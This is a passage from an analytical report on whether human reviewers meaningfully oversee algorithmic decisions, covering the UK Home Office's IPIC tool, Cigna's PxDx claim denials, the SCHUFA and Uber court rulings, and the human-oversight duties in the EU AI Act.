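The required explanation is usually only a tick, which adds little work compared with reading a file. Accepting a recommendation also creates work, because the official has to book the action. The imbalance probably matters most when she hasn't read the file. Suppose she has 40 recommendations to clear in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can check 32 of them. She could accept the other eight without giving a reason, but to reject or hold any of them she would have to name a problem she hasn't looked for.

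The person signing could tick a reason at random, but she would then have put a false statement on the record. Accepting without reading leaves no such trace, because the record looks the same as it would after a careful check.

Privacy International also objects that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This leaves more time to turn a rejection into an acceptance, but it might also encourage unsure officials to reject, because they can still correct a mistake.

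The Home Office has good reason to ask officials why they reject cases, since the answers can show which rules need fixing. The government generally defends IPIC on the grounds that it helps caseworkers prioritise and so makes the work more efficient, which is believable. A full check of every case need not be expensive. At 15 minutes each, checking 41,000 people once would take 10,250 hours, or about six officials working full-time for a year. If officials don't have that time, it is because of the workload the Home Office has set them.

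Careful checking would still miss some errors. Privacy International points out that the Home Office has listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC and the main case records contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Officials also start from the list of people the software has recommended, so nothing prompts them to look at anyone the rules wrongly left out.

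IPIC still appears to be in use or on trial. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, lists it among the tools that the government is trialling or using to prioritise and assess cases. In November 2024 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents under an exemption for immigration controls. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025, alleging that IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring, break privacy law. Open Rights Group complains in *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’* (2026) that officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests for information or to redact their answers.

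None of this shows that officials rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations. The Home Office could test this by having independent caseworkers review a random sample of cases without knowing what IPIC had recommended, then counting how many of the wrong recommendations its officials had rejected. The acceptance rate alone would not be enough, for the same reason that it is weak evidence of how carefully developers check the commands they approve.

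### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match under Cigna's rules, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

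Cigna doctors did not need to open a patient's file to deny a claim, and they could get through fifty claims in ten seconds. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read five words in 1.2 seconds. A doctor might glance at a procedure and a diagnosis in that time, but could not read a medical history. Few of the reviews could have been much longer than this average, because spending two minutes on just 1% of the claims would have used up all the recorded time.

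All 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for two months. The doctor who signed 60,000 denials in a month would have had under ten seconds for each, even if she had done nothing else during a 160-hour working month.

Cigna replied that PxDx is not AI. According to The Hospitalist, the company explained that it uses technology to verify coding. Cigna said that the system covers common, low-cost procedures and doesn't keep patients from getting care, because the check comes after treatment. Patients may still get an unexpected bill.

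The reply answers an accusation of using AI, but it doesn't explain what the doctor contributes. When a claim can be settled by comparing two codes, software can do it and the doctor's signature adds nothing. But somebody has to look at the patient's records to decide whether the patient needed a test. Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims as "not medically necessary", which sounds like a decision that requires those records.

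In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the US House committee responsible for health insurance, wrote to Cigna about PxDx. According to ProPublica, her letter mentioned that about 80% of a different group of denials, refusals of requests made before treatment, had been overturned. That figure can't be applied to PxDx, and Rodgers qualified it with "if these figures are at all illustrative". Patients may also be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Still, the figure suggests that a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the denials were right.

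Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They argue that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the lawsuit and let the rest proceed. The outcome could affect other insurers, because many states require a medical director to review patients' files before denying a claim on medical grounds.

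### Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a rule requiring a person to make the final decision can do harm as well as fail to help. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms that prescribed some form of human oversight. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A public body wants to use an algorithm that makes serious errors or treats some groups unfairly.
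2. A policy allows this as long as a person oversees the algorithm or has the final say.
3. People are generally bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong, so the errors remain.
4. The public body can nevertheless present the system as safe because a person is in charge.
5. When someone is harmed, attention turns to the person who made the final decision and away from those who chose and designed the system.

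The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is a claim about evidence. It holds for the doctors with the failing heart-sound aid and for Anthropic's testers, but less well for the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who often compensated for risk scores that were too low. Green's proposal allows for this variation. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

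This would put the burden of proof on the agency, where it belongs because the agency controls the data needed to test the oversight. It would also be slow, and agencies might respond by keeping existing procedures that are worse than the algorithm. They usually don't have to prove that those procedures work.

PxDx is a private system, but it fits Green's account well. State rules required review by a medical director, and at Cigna that review lasted about a second. The signature made a denial by software look like a doctor's judgement. But the same rules also gave Kisting-Leung and Smiley grounds to sue. If the law had let insurers deny claims automatically, the 1.2 seconds would not have mattered in court. A requirement for human review can therefore protect people even when a company ignores it, provided that someone can discover how the review was done, which in this case took leaked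 documents.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a related problem, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

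One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on these.

A person who oversees an automated system can face criminal charges when it causes harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

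An immigration official could end up in a similar position. The Home Office tells staff to check the main case records before every decision, so an official who accepts a wrong recommendation without checking them has broken the instructions. Her managers can point to those instructions, even if they also set targets that she could not meet while following them. The idea fits Cigna's doctors less well, because most of the blame went to the company and the doctors were better able than a pilot in an emergency to stop and open a file.

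Blame can also move from the person to the algorithm. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation, while the underlying risk information stayed the same. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime is less exposed to blame if an algorithm recommended the release.

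If immigration officials think in the same way, fear of blame may do more than the missing tick box to make them accept the system's recommendations. An official who rejects a recommendation to remove someone will have to defend that choice alone if the person later commits a crime. If she accepts it and the removal was wrong, she can say that the system recommended it.

### What people can add

The usual reply to Green is that people, unlike software, can bring in facts that the rules don't cover, hear an appeal and change their minds, and be held responsible for the result. This is true of a person with enough time and authority, but the official or doctor who signs may not have them.

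Staff can contribute useful facts and still be unable to correct a system, as happened with border records in the UK. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, which handles watch lists at the border. Previously a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Under Helios, staff could not amend records and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data, but they had no dedicated way to report them. Managers also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

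The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that in the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests for corrections to the old team, which could no longer make them. The Home Office opened a temporary reporting route in October 2025, a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Some of the errors had led officers to detain people for additional checks. Helios is separate from IPIC, and these were errors in records rather than in recommendations. But the case is good evidence that front-line staff notice mistakes, and that this only helps if someone can act on what they report.

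Evidence on whether officials improve on algorithmic advice is mixed. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court gave a judge a risk score for some defendants and withheld it for others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than leaving them to the judge. In the study of pretrial release described earlier, nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the courts used different tools and a judge can more easily improve on a weak one.

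From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but rarely did. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they changed it in about 0.6% of cases. Without an independent check of the profiles, this could mean that the software was nearly always right or that the clerks seldom questioned it. The first explanation is hard to believe because the profiles were based on a short questionnaire about a person's chances of finding work.

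Appeals can correct errors that the first reviewer missed, because the affected person has the missing facts and a strong reason to supply them. But she has to know that there is something to challenge. A Cigna member at least receives a bill, which alerts her. Privacy International found that the Home Office told migrants nothing about IPIC or how it used their data, so a migrant could contest a decision without knowing that it began with a recommendation based on a wrong record.

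An official can take responsibility for a decision only if she can explain it. After accepting thousands of recommendations without recording a reason, she is unlikely to remember why she accepted a particular one. The Home Office could require officials to write one sentence for each acceptance, citing a fact from the case notes that supports the action. Writing these sentences for 41,000 people would take about 340 hours, at half a minute each. Some officials would paste the same sentence into every case, but an auditor could find those cases easily, which is impossible when officials record no reason.

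## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Two European Union laws deal directly with the person who signs a decision that software has prepared. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 goes further and will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for hiring, lending and immigration.

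### Article 22 and a refused loan

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the organisation needs the decision for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

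An organisation can try to get around the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process and arguing that Article 22 no longer applies. Courts have therefore had to decide how much that person must contribute.

The best-known case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, so she went to court.

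The question eventually reached the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There is a decision. The Court read this broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by itself.
3. The decision has legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

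The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling did not get OQ her loan or end credit scoring. According to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

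The Court's test measures how much the score influences the decision, which is easier to establish than how carefully anyone reviewed it. Like an approval rate, the test can't distinguish careful staff who rarely need to overrule an accurate score from staff who accept scores without checking them. This matters less for someone in OQ's position, because in either case only SCHUFA can explain the score.

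### Uber's two reviewers

SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but in a case the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had decided eight months earlier, the software and the reviewers were both Uber's own. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app.

Uber said people had made the final decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two employees reviewed the case. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, on the earlier trial, adds that the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The first court accepted this as human involvement, but Turner (2023) reports that the appeal court overturned its decision on this point.

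Three of the four drivers won the argument about automation. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

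The three drivers also won access to information about the automated decisions. Uber had refused to provide it, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit it. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (roughly, "explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) expects this ruling and two linked ones to have major consequences for the right to an explanation.

An interview with the driver is useful evidence of a real review, but a reviewer can listen to the driver and then simply follow the software's recommendation. Another might study the trip records closely without phoning anybody. The more lasting lesson is that the organisation has to show what its reviewers did. A record containing only a click on "accept", as IPIC's can, would be weak evidence in such a case.

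The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the investigation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* reports that the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber had temporarily suspended some drivers suspected of fraud, and the regulator also found that a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber disputes the second finding and says that suspensions were usually brief. Even a brief suspension stops a driver from earning through the app, so a careful review afterwards cannot prevent all the harm.

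The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit and has since added a similar test to its own version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This clearer definition would make a token signature harder to defend as human involvement. But the Act also weakens the requirement for human involvement, because it allows solely automated decisions in many more situations if the organisation offers safeguards such as human intervention on request.

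### What the AI Act requires of providers and employers

Article 22 mostly matters when somebody challenges a decision. The AI Act is meant to make oversight possible before anyone uses the system. It divides the work between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product, tell the deployer what to put in place, or do both.

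For a tool that scores job applicants, the provider would have to enable the reviewer to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the tool can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. She might notice that scores for applicants from one region have suddenly dropped.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. She needs to know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of success or a place in the top 30%.
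- Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The mention of automation bias is unusual because few laws name a psychological tendency. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) think it looks out of place, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can impair a review just as easily (*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*). Awareness of the bias may also do little by itself. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when a language model's output contained deliberate errors.

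Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose the software makes 100 wrong matches and each reviewer catches 60% of them. One reviewer would let 40 through, and two would let 16 through if their mistakes were independent (0.4 × 0.4). In practice, both look at the same blurred photograph, so their mistakes will overlap and more than 16 will get through. The number may rise further if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the match.

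Adding a second reviewer also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, a pair would reject 19%. EU or national law can waive the two-reviewer rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology. Uber's case is another warning, because Uber also required two reviewers to agree.

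Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority is an important addition to Article 14, because a recruiter may have a working override button but no real authority if her manager restores the software's ranking whenever she changes it.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and immigration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

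The delay was largely due to missing technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act, so the standards will determine much of what oversight means in practice. In 2024, Sterz and colleagues wrote that work on them was still at an early stage and warned that a court could later find that a standard fell short of the "effective" oversight that Article 14 requires. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has explained exactly how companies should meet the duty or who the person in the loop should be.

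### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 does not define "effective". Sterz and colleagues, a team of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, propose that a person overseeing a system is effective if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
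- Self-control: she can decide what to do and carry it out, which she can't if she is exhausted or can no longer pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The table compares these conditions with the Act.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to override and stop the system; authority from the employer | Only seconds in which to intervene; a manager who reverses overrides |
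| Epistemic access | Understanding of the system's limits and output; competence and training | No time to read the file; faulty input data |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | Fatigue; hours of uneventful monitoring |
| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing directly | Targets that reward speed; fear of having to justify an override |

The Act is strongest on causal power, the overseer's ability to change what the system does, partly because an inspector can test it by pressing the stop button. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power. One example is a broken stop button, which is a placebo control in a setting where someone could get hurt.

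The Act covers only part of the information a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4), which lists what a reviewer must be able to do, mentions the system's output but not its input. A child-welfare screener in Allegheny County could have understood what a risk score meant without knowing that it was based on wrong data.

Sterz and colleagues also read the powers to override and stop a system as evidence that the Act addresses self-control. This reading seems generous, because a stop button does not keep a tired person alert. Their own example is a job monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is too dull for anyone to stay focused. A company could give this worker every power listed in Article 14 and still lack effective oversight once the worker's attention lapsed.

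A small study shows how quickly workload becomes a problem. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. They told participants that university rules required a person to check an AI system's grading, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. The exercises were short and nothing was at stake, but a conscientious new reviewer would probably do the same.

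Intentions are the hardest condition to write into law. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must invite the strongest candidates and keep the software from treating candidates unfairly. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates whom the software ranks lower, her two duties conflict. Having to account for her decisions might make her more careful, but if she has to justify only her overrides, as in IPIC, it might also discourage her from overriding the software.

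McClune argues that AI systems penalise the person the Act relies on, because a model can respond poorly to correction and leave the user no option but to start again. She also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They had the necessary power and presumably the knowledge, but a high volume of work gave them a reason to avoid doing it themselves. Article 26 requires "support", which a court could interpret as including enough time. The Act's heavy fines also give employers a reason to take oversight seriously, though mainly where a regulator can detect a bad review.

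Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also determine whether somebody is morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, a reviewer with 15 seconds per case bears at most part of the blame for a decision she could not examine, and the employer who set her workload shares it. This is a useful answer to the problem of the moral crumple zone, although a court would apply its own rules on liability.

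Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much knowledge or attention is enough to meet the four conditions, because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. An organisation can use the conditions to identify why its oversight might fail, but it needs evidence from actual decisions to know whether it is failing.

### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

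The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run one of the largest tests of human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

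The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups:

- 460 people decided without AI.
- 474 had a "fair" AI tool, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had a "generic" tool, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told participants which kind of tool they had and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The warning seems to have made little difference, since people followed the generic tool as often as the fair one.

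Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair tool, and with the generic tool they discriminated against women. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality. People's own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the tool clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either tool. But the generic tool still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of gender bias, so a reviewer can distrust an AI system in general and still be swayed by some of its bias.

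The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Commission, concludes from the study that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on what oversight is compared with. A generic tool deciding alone would always have picked the applicant with the higher grade, whereas people often picked the other one. People therefore probably weakened the tool's discrimination considerably compared with full automation, although the experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. They didn't do so because they recognised bias, since they weakened the fair tool's recommendations just as much.

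The incentives also made the test hard, because participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well and nothing for treating them fairly. The generic tool also predicted performance more accurately. About 91% of its predictions were correct, compared with 85% for the fair tool, though the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the tool. Reviewers whose job was to look for discrimination might have done better, but the conflict is realistic because many employers will give oversight to people who also have hiring or lending targets.

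Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that researchers have rarely compared the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together, despite a large literature on algorithmic fairness.

In defence of the duty, Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which people, including the Allegheny screeners, caught a system's errors, though they agree that the evidence is mixed. They argue against giving up on oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. *Better together*, which examines the link between oversight and fairness in the AI Act, considers accountability and empathy as well as discrimination. A rejected applicant may want somebody to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to offer her a human contact, but it doesn't show that a reviewer will protect applicants who never complain.

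Better design could also make reviewers' work more manageable. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that suggest a set of possible answers with a known probability, such as 95%, of including the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the software proceeds alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some experiments, people using such systems were more accurate when they could not choose anything outside the set. That restriction would be awkward under Article 14, because reviewers could not correct the system when the right answer was missing from the set.

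In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed that policymakers not rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. Green had made a similar demand of public agencies. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require deployers to measure that share. A company could measure it by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, or by giving reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The second test would also reveal the reviewers' own bias.
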